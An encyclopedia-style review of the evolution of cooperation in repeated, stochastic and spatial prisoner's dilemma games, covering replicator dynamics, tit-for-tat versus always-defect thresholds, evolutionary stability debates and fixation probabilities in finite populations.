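# Repeated, stochastic and spatial prisoner's dilemma games and the evolution of cooperation

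## The prisoner's dilemma in an evolving population

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual defection leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. Biologists and social scientists use the game to study how cooperation can arise and last among competing individuals, whether microbes, animals or people. In its simplest evolutionary form, where members of a large population meet at random and play once, cooperators die out. Much of the later research changes this setting by having the same players meet repeatedly, adding chance to the model, or restricting interactions to neighbours.

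Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, are usually credited with devising the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual who is likely to return the help. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton modelled that argument as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1981.

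### The payoffs

Four payoffs define the game: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player facing a cooperator gets T by defecting but only R by cooperating, and a player facing a defector gets P by defecting but only S by cooperating. Defection therefore gives the higher payoff in both cases, even though both players would get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. For repeated games, theorists usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, because otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

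Most of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people, each of whose blood contains a factor that the other lacks: giving blood costs the donor something and benefits the recipient more. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

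| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

In the donation game, a player gains exactly c by defecting, whatever the other player does. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain can depend on the other player's choice. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Results for the donation game therefore don't always hold for other prisoner's dilemmas. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) found that in one network model of the donation game, either cooperators or defectors win, while in the general game the two types can also coexist, or the winner can depend on which type was more common at the start.

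### Why defectors take over

Classical game theory concerns players who reason about what to do. In the evolutionary version, as *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes it, each player follows a fixed strategy, and strategies with high payoffs spread. They may spread because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them, and the same mathematics describes both cases.

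Suppose that a share x of a very large population cooperates and the rest defect. The population is well-mixed, meaning that every individual is equally likely to meet every other, so both types meet a cooperator with probability x. Their average payoffs are

cooperators: x(b − c) + (1 − x)(−c) = bx − c

defectors: xb + (1 − x)·0 = bx

Cooperators earn c less than defectors at every value of x. The size of the benefit b does not affect this difference, because both types receive the benefit equally often when individuals meet at random.

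The replicator dynamics turn this payoff gap into a rate of change. In this equation, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. For two strategies it reduces to x(1 − x) times the difference between their payoffs, which here gives

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so the share of cooperators falls. With b = 3 and c = 1, it drops from 99% to 1% in about 9.2 units of time. Selection steadily lowers the average payoff, (b − c)x, from 1.98 to 0.02 over the same period. Cooperators also decline in the general prisoner's dilemma, because their payoff minus that of defectors is x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P), and both terms are negative.

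The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the same equation from a rule for successive generations, in which a type's share in the next generation is its current share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. If every individual has a baseline fitness of 10 and half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 10.5, defectors have 11.5, and the average is 11. The cooperators' share then drops from 50% to 47.7% in one generation. When the changes between generations are small, the differential equation approximates them well.

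A second way to analyse the game leaves out the path of change and asks only whether a rare newcomer can spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought this approach into wide use in 1973 with the evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, one of two conditions holds:

- A earns more against A than B does.
- A and B earn the same against A, but A earns more against B than B does against itself.

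Defection passes the test by the first condition, since a defector among defectors earns 0 and a cooperator among them earns −1. Cooperation fails because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while they earn 2. The test covers only rare invaders. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a stable strategy may still be replaced by an alternative that enters above a certain share of the population, which they call the invasion barrier. This does not help cooperators in the one-shot game, where they earn less than defectors at every frequency, but it matters in the repeated game.

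### Repeated and spatial games

In a repeated game, the same two players meet for several rounds. After each round they play another with probability w, the continuation probability, so a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten rounds if w = 0.9. A strategy is now a rule that can depend on past moves. Three strategies are especially common in the literature. ALLC always cooperates, and ALLD always defects. Tit-for-tat (TFT), the winner of Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

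Two TFT players cooperate throughout, and with w = 0.9 each earns 20 points on average. When TFT meets ALLD, the TFT player loses 1 point in the first round and the defector gains 3, and neither scores afterwards. Cooperation based on such responses to a partner's past moves is called direct reciprocity. However, TFT always cooperates with ALLC, and the two strategies earn identical payoffs against themselves and each other, so TFT meets neither condition for evolutionary stability.

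In the traditional spatial game, each player occupies a site on a grid and plays only with its nearest neighbours. More generally, the players are the nodes of a network and play with those they are linked to. The links usually also determine who can replace or copy whom, which matters as much as the game itself. A well-mixed population is the special case in which every node is linked equally to every other, so Nowak and colleagues use it as the reference point for measuring the effect of any other structure.

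### Three meanings of "stochastic"

Chance enters these models in three separate places, and the word "stochastic" covers them all.

Chance can affect the players' moves. A player who intends to cooperate may defect by mistake, and a strategy may itself be probabilistic, such as one that forgives each defection with probability 1/3. Errors change the repeated game considerably. A single mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat (TFT) players starts a chain of retaliation that TFT cannot end.

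The replicator dynamics assume an infinite population, in which the type with the higher payoff always gains. In a finite population, chance also affects who reproduces. Even if two types have exactly the same fitness, as Nowak and colleagues point out, one of them will eventually take over, and occasionally a harmful mutant does so. Biologists call this random drift. A mutant's fixation probability is the chance that its descendants come to make up the whole population. For a neutral mutant among N individuals, it is 1/N. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* defines selection as favouring cooperators over defectors if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

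The payoffs may also change from one round to the next. The same paper considers two donation games with the same cost but different benefits, where only mutual cooperation leads the players to the more valuable game. Game theorists call a repeated game with changing payoffs a stochastic game. The name is slightly misleading, since it also covers games in which the players' moves alone determine which game comes next.

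### Assortment

Cooperators lose in a well-mixed population because they receive no more help than defectors do. To see what would have to change, let p be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates and q the probability that a defector's partner does. A cooperator earns bp − c on average and a defector earns bq. Cooperators therefore earn more when

b(p − q) > c.

The gap p − q measures assortment, the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Bergstrom calls it the index of assortativity in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*. With b = 3 and c = 1, it has to exceed one third for cooperators to earn more than defectors.

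When individuals in an infinite population meet at random, p and q are equal and the inequality fails. Cooperators do slightly worse in a finite population because they cannot meet themselves, so each has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. This makes p − q equal to −1/(N − 1), and cooperators fall behind defectors by c + b/(N − 1). *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* derives the same figure directly from the payoffs. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is 1.03 points in a population of 100 and 2 points in a population of four.

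In the simplest model with a positive gap, from *Positive negative selective assortment*, a player meets its own type with probability α and a random member of the population otherwise. Here p − q equals α, and cooperators do better if αb > c. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, under which helping relatives evolves if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals. For full siblings r is one half, so the rule predicts cooperation between them when b is more than twice c, as in the running example.

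Kinship is only one possible source of assortment. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) separates the two with a thought experiment in which either of two genes, A or B, causes a bacterium to make a costly enzyme that benefits its partner. An experimenter pairs every carrier of A with a carrier of B, and pairs the cells that make no enzyme with one another. Both genes spread, although carriers of the same gene never help each other. The example is artificial, as Fletcher and Doebeli admit, but it shows that altruism can spread when altruists are paired with each other, even if they don't share the gene that causes it.

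Repetition can produce assortment of this kind even when players meet at random. In a population that is half TFT and half ALLD, with w = 0.9, a TFT player has a cooperating partner in 50% of rounds on average, because other TFT players always cooperate with it. An ALLD player has one in only 5%, because TFT stops cooperating with it after the first round. A TFT player also cooperates in only 55% of rounds, whereas an unconditional cooperator would cooperate in all of them. TFT averages 0.95 points per round, against 0.15 for ALLD.

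Spatial structure has a similar effect on players who have no memory. Offspring and imitators appear close to the individuals they resemble, so cooperators form clusters. On a square grid with a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours out of four, and a defector there has one. This difference of one half is enough for the cooperator to earn more than the defector when b = 3 and c = 1. A single cooperator surrounded by defectors has no such advantage.

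However, the inequality compares earnings, and higher earnings do not guarantee that a type will spread in a spatial model, because neighbours who help each other may also compete for the same sites. Nowak and colleagues report that on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, one common rule for replacing individuals completely cancels the benefit of structure, while another preserves it.

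Researchers disagree about how much assortment explains. Fletcher and Doebeli regard it as the most fundamental requirement for altruism, underlying both kin selection and reciprocity. Nowak and colleagues object to treating relatedness as the universal cause of cooperation, because theorists can then adjust r to fit any case. They also argue that assortment is the result of a mechanism, not a mechanism itself. The two positions overlap, since Fletcher and Doebeli also see the main problem as finding the biological processes that bring help to cooperators. The inequality gives the condition such a process must meet, but not which processes meet it or how often they occur.

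### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied those questions using mathematical analysis, computer tournaments and simulated evolution. Mathematical analysis gives exact conditions on b, c, w or the number of neighbours under which cooperators win, but usually for only a few strategies in an idealised population. Tournaments show which of the submitted strategies scores best against the rest, a result that depends on which strategies are entered. Simulated evolution generates strategies by mutation and can handle errors and irregular networks that are too complex to solve algebraically, but each finding holds only for the settings simulated.

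Laboratory experiments with people test whether players use strategies like those in the models, and whether they copy successful neighbours, as many spatial models assume. These experiments reveal little about what selection would do over many generations. Researchers can observe selection directly in microbes, where the payoffs are survival and growth, and can study animals to learn whether reciprocal help occurs in nature. In both cases, they first have to establish that the costs and benefits form a prisoner's dilemma.

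## Mathematical analysis of the repeated game

Whether repetition favors cooperation depends on how likely another round is and on how partners respond to defection. The conditions for tit-for-tat (TFT) and always defect (ALLD) follow from simple algebra. More general theorems concern which strategies can persist once they are common.

### Known and unknown endings

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so they play it as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and both defect. Both foresee this, so they know that cooperating in the ninth round cannot earn cooperation in the tenth, and they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in all ten. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

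Selection can produce the same result without any foresight. With b = 3 and c = 1, two TFT players earn 20 points each over ten rounds. A mutant that plays TFT for nine rounds and then defects earns 21 against TFT, so it spreads. Once everyone defects in the tenth round, each player earns 18, and a mutant that also defects in the ninth earns 19. Each step gives the mutant one extra point but eventually lowers everyone's score by two. Cressman (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that mutual defection is stable when the number of rounds is known, and that any mixed starting population evolves towards a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, all Nash equilibria lead to defection in every round.

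For players who reason, the backward induction argument requires each to be sure that the other is rational, and sure that the other is sure of this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues, in which a player who sees some chance of facing TFT can rationally cooperate until close to the end. People playing long games of known length behave roughly this way.

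If the game continues after each round with constant probability w, no round is known in advance to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. After any round, the players can expect w/(1 − w) more rounds, which is nine if w = 0.9. Economists often treat w as a discount factor for future payoffs instead, and the mathematics is the same.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected in 1983 that real partnerships do have an upper limit. A shopkeeper and a customer know they will make fewer than a trillion transactions, so backward induction could start from that limit. A game with constant w has no such limit, however. If w fell over time, the players would have to agree on the exact round at which the future became too unlikely to matter, which the encyclopedia calls implausible.

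### When TFT resists defectors

Against TFT, a defector gains b only once, while another TFT player gains b − c in each of 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. ALLD therefore cannot invade a population of TFT players if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

which simplifies to

w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to exceed one third, so matches need to last just over 1.5 rounds on average. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with w in place of relatedness. A player who cooperates gives up c now and gets back b if there is another round.

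Every other cooperative strategy also requires this condition. The harshest response to a defection is never to cooperate again. The defector then loses at most b − c in each later round, or w(b − c)/(1 − w) in total. This loss exceeds the immediate gain of c only if w > c/b. Van Veelen and García's *In and out of Equilibrium II* (2012) likewise finds that ALLD is the only equilibrium strategy when w is below c/b, in a model with a small payoff penalty for more complex strategies.

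Axelrod and Hamilton gave a condition for prisoner's dilemmas in general. TFT responds only to the other player's last move, so anyone playing against it is always in one of two situations: TFT is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. A best response can make the same choice each time a situation recurs. That leaves three patterns to compare: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Their expected payoffs against TFT are

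always cooperating: R/(1 − w)

always defecting: T + wP/(1 − w)

alternating: (T + wS)/(1 − w²)

Neither of the last two beats the first if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

In the donation game both fractions equal c/b. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they are 1/2 and 2/3, so alternation is the greater threat to TFT and w must be at least 2/3.

### How many TFT players it takes to invade

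ALLD is also hard to dislodge. A lone TFT player among defectors loses c in every match, while the defectors around it earn almost exactly zero. TFT players can make up this loss only by meeting each other. If their share of a well-mixed population is x, the average payoffs per match are

TFT: x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c

ALLD: xb

TFT earns more when

x > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, TFT's threshold for invading ALLD is about 5.6%. It falls to 0.5% at w = 0.99 and rises to 50% at w = 0.5. Van Veelen and García derived a general lower bound on the share that a mutant strategy needs to invade ALLD. With no cost of complexity, this bound equals TFT's threshold, so no strategy that cooperates with its own kind can invade ALLD from a smaller share than TFT can.

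In a population of a thousand, 56 TFT players would have to be present at once to reach the threshold. The replicator dynamics explain why they would then take over, but not how so many came to be there. Fewer newcomers would be enough if they met one another more often than by chance, because the outcome depends on how often they play together.

### The folk theorem

Above the threshold, both TFT and ALLD are equilibrium strategies, and there are many others. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) established the folk theorem for discounted games in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Under this theorem, any pair of average payoffs that the players could obtain from some pattern of moves can arise in equilibrium if both payoffs exceed P and w is close enough to 1. This is because each player can threaten to defect for good if the other departs from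 the pattern.

Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other in every second round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first averages 0.5 points per round and the second 2.5. The exploited player still does better than under permanent defection, so the arrangement can last.

*Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (Maskin, 2009) gives an example in which the players earn equal but inefficient payoffs. Players using the strategy ALT cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, and they switch to permanent defection if anyone breaks the pattern. Two ALT players average 1 point per round, half of what full cooperation would bring, yet neither can gain by deviating. A cycle of one cooperative round and two defections yields an average of 2/3 of a point per round, and longer runs of defection bring the average arbitrarily close to zero. Maskin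 concludes that the theory makes almost no clear predictions and is "practically unfalsifiable".

This problem remains under stricter definitions of equilibrium. Subgame perfection, a common refinement, requires strategies to remain best responses after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if both players followed their strategies. According to the encyclopedia, a version of the folk theorem holds for these equilibria too. Permanent retaliation meets this requirement, but TFT generally doesn't.

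### Drift from TFT to ALLC to ALLD

Theorists hoped that evolution would narrow down the equilibria. If a strategy is a best response to itself, no mutant can do better against it than it does against itself, but a mutant can do equally well. For example, an ALLC mutant among TFT players earns exactly what they do, so in a finite population its share can grow by chance.

As ALLC becomes more common, defectors meet more players they can exploit. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a rare defector earns 3 points against a TFT player and 30 against an ALLC player, while TFT and ALLC players each earn 20. Defectors do better than both once ALLC's share exceeds 1 − c/(wb), or about 63%.

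This does not yet mean that they take over. Defectors harm ALLC players more than TFT players, who lose only in the first round. When all three strategies are present, the replicator equation for the share x of TFT works out as

dx/dt = xy(18x − 1),

where y is the share of ALLD. TFT therefore gains whenever it makes up more than 1/18 of the population, the same 5.6% as before, regardless of how the rest divides between ALLC and ALLD. If TFT has drifted down to 30% when the first defectors arrive, they grow to about 4% of the population and then die out, leaving TFT at about 46%. Only if TFT has fallen below 5.6% does ALLD replace everyone. Occasional defectors thus help to preserve TFT, and cooperation is most at risk when they have been absent for a long time.

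### Why no strategy is evolutionarily stable

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every strategy without a random element shares TFT's weakness. For any such strategy, other strategies behave identically towards it and differ only in how they would respond to moves it never makes. These neutral mutants earn the same as the resident strategy, which therefore cannot meet the definition of evolutionary stability.

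Boyd and Lorberbaum thought this cast doubt on Axelrod's conclusions, since Axelrod and Hamilton had described TFT as evolutionarily stable. Part of the disagreement was over definitions, which, according to the encyclopedia, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak clarified. Many strategies are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant does better, and these strategies support every level of cooperation from none to full.

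Bendor and Swistak also asked how large an invading group a strategy can withstand. No strategy can resist every invading group as large as the group already using it. As w approaches 1, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once come close to that limit, which gives some support to Axelrod's view of what made TFT successful. However, a series of small neutral invasions can reduce the resident strategy to less than half of the population, and its resistance is then no longer guaranteed.

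*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) showed that such erosion is always possible when w is large enough. Whatever equilibrium a population is in, some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage it would not otherwise have. This is called an indirect invasion, and the path from TFT through ALLC to ALLD is one example.

Defection is vulnerable in the same way. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen describe a route out of ALLD that starts with suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which defects in the first round and then copies the other player. STFT always defects against ALLD, so it can enter the population by neutral drift. A second mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies. STFT copies its first move, so both cooperate from the second round on. With w = 0.9, this mutant earns 17 points against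 STFT and loses 1.9 against ALLD, so it gains an advantage once STFT exceeds about 10% of the population.

By these two routes, a population leaves defection more easily than cooperation, because STFT has to drift up only to 10%, whereas TFT has to drift down below 5.6%. But a population can leave each equilibrium by many routes, so comparing these two does not show how long it stays in either state.

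### What changes when players make mistakes

Neutral mutants can drift because the situations in which they would behave differently never arise. For example, TFT and ALLC respond differently to a defection, but nobody defects in a population made up of the two. If players occasionally make mistakes, every sequence of moves occurs with some probability, so these differences affect payoffs. Boyd (1989) showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence.

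ALLD meets this condition. When an ALLD player cooperates by mistake, an STFT mutant cooperates in the next round and loses a point without gaining anything in return. STFT therefore earns slightly less than ALLD and can no longer enter the population by neutral drift.

Ordinary TFT does not meet the condition. After one mistaken defection, two TFT players take turns defecting. With w = 0.9, the player whose turn it is to retaliate can expect about 11 points from following TFT and 20 from cooperating instead. Boyd found that a modified TFT is stable. It belongs to a general kind of strategy, studied earlier by the economist Robert Sugden, in which a player who defects by mistake atones by being more cooperative afterwards. If the player atones by accepting one retaliation without responding to it, the injured player earns 3 points in that round instead of 2. An ALLC mutant never retaliates,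 so it misses this gain and selection removes it.

Mistakes therefore restore stability, but in Boyd's analysis they stabilize defection as well as cooperation. In *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) reached the stronger conclusion that any evolutionarily stable strategy for the prisoner's dilemma in their model must be almost fully cooperative.

Maskin explains the argument using ALT. Eventually a mistake breaks the alternating pattern, and two ALT players defect from then on. Consider a mutant that behaves like ALT until the pattern breaks and then cooperates once as a signal. If the other player also cooperates in that round, the mutant continues to cooperate. Otherwise it defects permanently. The mutant earns the same long-run average against ALT as ALT does, but after the break it earns nearly 2 points per round against another mutant, where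 ALT would earn nothing. The mutant therefore spreads, and a similar one can invade any other inefficient strategy. Cooperative strategies can resist such invasions. For example, win-stay, lose-shift, under which a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, does so when b = 3 and c = 1.

Boyd disagrees with Fudenberg and Maskin about ALLD because they make different assumptions about the future. Fudenberg and Maskin let both the chance of a mistake and the discount on future payoffs approach zero. Players then care only about their long-run average payoff, so spending one round on a signal doesn't hurt them. If w is fixed below 1, signalling lowers a mutant's payoff, and a sufficiently rare mutant meets its own kind too seldom to make up the loss. The invasion threshold for ALLD also depends on w, falling to zero as w approaches 1.

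The efficiency result is thus most convincing for very long partnerships. With w = 0.9 and a 1% chance of error per move, only about one match in six contains a mistake. In the others, a mutant that waits for a mistake before signaling never signals. Bernergård, in *Evolution and Cooperation*, also states that these stable strategies exist when strategies are restricted to finite complexity, which excludes rules that no finite machine could follow.

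### What changes when complexity is costly

A second attempt to single out cooperation starts from the idea that simple strategies have an advantage over complicated ones. Theorists represent each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, and measure its complexity by counting the states. ALLC and ALLD need one state each, while TFT needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

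Complexity costs make TFT easier for ALLC to invade. Two TFT players never use their defecting state with each other, so ALLC does equally well against TFT with a simpler machine. This gives ALLC a small advantage, so it no longer needs drift to spread. More generally, selection removes any punishment that a strategy does not use when playing against itself. Van Veelen and García proved that with these costs, even a neutrally stable strategy has to defect in the first round. Cooperative machines can survive by starting with defection and then cooperating only if the other player's moves match their own.

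Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, concluded that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable in evolution. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperation in almost every round. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, analysed the same infinitely repeated game and found that the only evolutionarily stable strategy is ALLD. The two analyses differ in the order in which they compare a resident strategy with a mutant:

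| | First | If equal | If still equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binmore and Samuelson** | Payoff against the resident | Payoff against the mutant | Number of states |
| **Volij** | Payoff against the resident | Number of states | Payoff against the mutant |

A mutant in a population of unconditional defectors (ALLD) can test its partners and cooperate with its own kind. Over infinitely many rounds the test doesn't lower its average payoff, so the mutant does as well against ALLD as ALLD does against itself. The mutant wins if this tie is broken by comparing payoffs against the mutant, as Binmore and Samuelson do, but loses if it is broken by comparing complexity, as Volij does.

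Volij defends the second order as the standard definition of evolutionary stability. A mutant's extra states lower its payoff in every match but benefit it only when it meets another mutant, which is rare at first. Binmore and Samuelson's criterion in effect assumes that the complexity cost is smaller than the gain from even these rare meetings. Volij also points out that the criterion can classify a strategy as stable when a simpler one would do equally well against it, so that the strategy is not a best response to itself.

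In Van Veelen and García's analysis, the outcome depends on the size of the complexity costs and of the population. When both are small, cooperative mutants can become established, much as Binmore and Samuelson assume. High costs and large populations favour defection, as in Volij's analysis. In their simulations of the infinitely repeated game, a cost of 0.1 points per state reduced cooperation almost to zero. Lowering the cost increased cooperation, but even without any cost it stayed below 100%. Some only partly cooperative strategies survive because mutants that triggered their otherwise unused punishments would do worse.

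### From possible equilibria to likely ones

Errors and complexity costs narrow the set of equilibria only under particular assumptions about the players' patience, the rarity of errors and the cost of complexity. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, add that even a stable strategy can be replaced in a finite population, because a mutant may by chance become common enough that selection no longer opposes it.

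Equilibrium analysis can therefore rule out cooperation when w is below c/b. Above that level, it can identify which strategies could last and which mutants could displace them. How often a population cooperates depends on which mutants appear, how often they appear, and how strong chance is relative to selection. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a simulated population of 512 automata with w = 0.75 moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen argue that the pattern of mutation may affect the average level of cooperation more than the sophistication of the strategies does. Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) inferred from the kinds of indirect invasion available that populations should on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative, a much looser prediction than permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

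## Mathematical analysis of chance in finite populations

With b = 3, c = 1 and an average of ten rounds per match, tit-for-tat (TFT) must make up about 5.6% of an infinite population before it gains on unconditional defectors (ALLD). In a population of 100, seven TFT players are enough, and the number of TFT players sometimes rises from a single mutant to seven by chance. Models of finite populations give the probability that this happens.

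### The Moran process

Most of these models use the Moran process, which P. A. P. Moran introduced for types with constant fitness. The population always has N members, and each step replaces one of them:

1. Every individual plays against every other. Its payoff π is its average over these matches.
2. Each individual's fitness is e^(βπ), where β is the selection strength. If β = 0.01, one extra point raises fitness by about 1%.
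3. One individual reproduces, and each has a chance proportional to its fitness.
4. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces a randomly chosen individual.

The same steps can describe learning, in which a random individual copies a teacher and successful individuals are more likely to be chosen as teachers. Some papers define fitness as 1 + βπ, which is almost the same when β is small.

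The number of mutants, i, rises by one if a mutant reproduces and a resident dies, and falls by one if a resident reproduces and a mutant dies. Let rᵢ be the residents' fitness divided by the mutants' fitness when there are i mutants. A fall is then rᵢ times as likely as a rise. Without further mutation, the process continues until one type disappears.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the fixation probability from this ratio. Let φᵢ be the chance that i mutants eventually take over. It must equal the average of its possible values after the next step, which gives

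φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = rᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

Each additional mutant thus raises the chance of takeover by rᵢ times as much as the one before. All these increases must add up to 1, because φ is 0 with no mutants and 1 with N. The fixation probability of a single mutant is therefore

ρ = 1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + …),

where the sum ends with the product of all N − 1 ratios.

### Why 1/N is the benchmark

If the mutant is neutral, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. This also follows from symmetry, because the whole population will eventually descend from one of its present members, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

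The benchmark can also be expressed in terms of rates. If each birth produces a mutant with probability u, then N births produce Nu mutants on average, of which Nuρ take over. For neutral mutants, ρ = 1/N, so this rate is u. When ρ exceeds 1/N, the new strategy replaces the old one faster than it would by drift alone, and theorists say that selection favours the replacement. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) describes this as still the natural criterion for the success of cooperation.

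A mutant with a fitness advantage can still be more likely to die out than to take over. In a population of 100, a mutant with a constant 10% fitness advantage takes over only 9% of the time, and one with a 1% advantage does so 1.6% of the time.

Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, distinguish selection for invasion from selection for replacement. Selection favours invasion if a single mutant is fitter than the residents, and replacement if the mutant's fixation probability ρ exceeds 1/N. These conditions are equivalent when fitness is constant. In a game, a mutant's fitness can change as the mutant becomes more common, so selection may oppose invasion but favour replacement.

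For example, with b = 3, c = 1, ten rounds per match, N = 100 and β = 0.01, a lone TFT player among defectors earns 1.03 points less than the average defector. TFT players earn less than defectors until there are seven of them. A single TFT mutant has a 14.0% chance of reaching seven copies, only slightly below the 14.3% for a neutral mutant. From there, TFT has a 19% chance of taking over the population, compared with 7% for a neutral mutant. Because the later advantage outweighs the early disadvantage, TFT's overall fixation probability is 2.7%, well above the neutral 1%.

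### The one-third law

In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, found a simple condition for such a replacement. It applies to two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves, so that each wins in an infinite population if it starts above a certain share. Let x* be the share that the mutant strategy needs. If selection is weak and the population is large, selection favours replacement when

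x* < 1/3.

The one-third follows from the formula for ρ. Under weak selection, each ratio rᵢ is approximately 1 minus β times the mutants' payoff advantage when there are i of them. The first ratio appears in all N − 1 products, the second in N − 2, and the last in only one. The mutants' payoffs therefore count most when mutants are rare, with a weight proportional to 1 − x, where x is their share of the population. Because the payoff advantage changes linearly with x, only the weighted average of x matters, and that average is 1/3. Traulsen and Hauert explain intuitively that a mutant meets its own type in one third of its matches on average over the course of an invasion.

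This makes it easy to find the condition for TFT. Let n be the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − w). If one third of its partners play TFT and two thirds play ALLD, a TFT player averages (b − c)n/3 − 2c/3 points per match and a defector b/3. TFT earns more if

n > (b + 2c)/(b − c),

which is 2.5 rounds when b = 3 and c = 1. An average of 2.5 rounds corresponds to w = 0.6, and at that value the deterministic invasion threshold, c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)), is exactly one third.

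Traulsen and Hauert also report that TFT never does better than ALLD in games of up to 1.5 rounds. Between 1.5 and 1.75 rounds, selection favours ALLD replacing TFT. Between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds, selection opposes either strategy replacing the other, although above 2 rounds TFT is more likely to replace ALLD than the reverse. Selection favours a single TFT mutant among defectors only above 2.5 rounds.

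Nowak and colleagues also gave an exact weak-selection condition for each population size. With b = 3 and c = 1, it requires more than 8.5 rounds for three individuals, 5.5 for four and 2.56 for a hundred. Cooperation is harder to establish in very small groups because a player who helps a partner helps one of its few competitors. With only two individuals, the defector gains 3 points and the TFT player loses 1, and later rounds cannot reverse this.

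These results led them to propose a new definition of evolutionary stability. In a finite population, a strategy is stable if selection opposes both invasion and replacement by any mutant. In a population of 100 playing ten-round matches, ALLD does not meet this definition, although it is evolutionarily stable in the traditional sense, because selection opposes invasion but not replacement.

### Population size and selection strength

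The one-third law describes large populations, but Nowak and colleagues found that TFT does best at intermediate sizes. The running example with β = 0.1 shows the same pattern:

| Population size | Neutral mutant | TFT mutant among ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 |

The threshold is a fixed share of the population, so the number of TFT players needed to reach it grows with N. In a population of 10,000, TFT must spread from one player to more than 550 while selection opposes it, and this almost never happens by drift.

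Stronger selection has a similar effect. In a population of 100, a TFT mutant's fixation probability is 2.7% at β = 0.01 and 4.7% at β = 0.1, but only 0.5% at β = 1. Traulsen and Hauert state that the law requires Nβ to be much smaller than 1. When Nβ is much larger than 1, the result of the replicator dynamics holds again, and a rare strategy below its threshold has almost no chance of fixation. The law is compatible with the deterministic analysis because the two describe different combinations of population size and selection strength.

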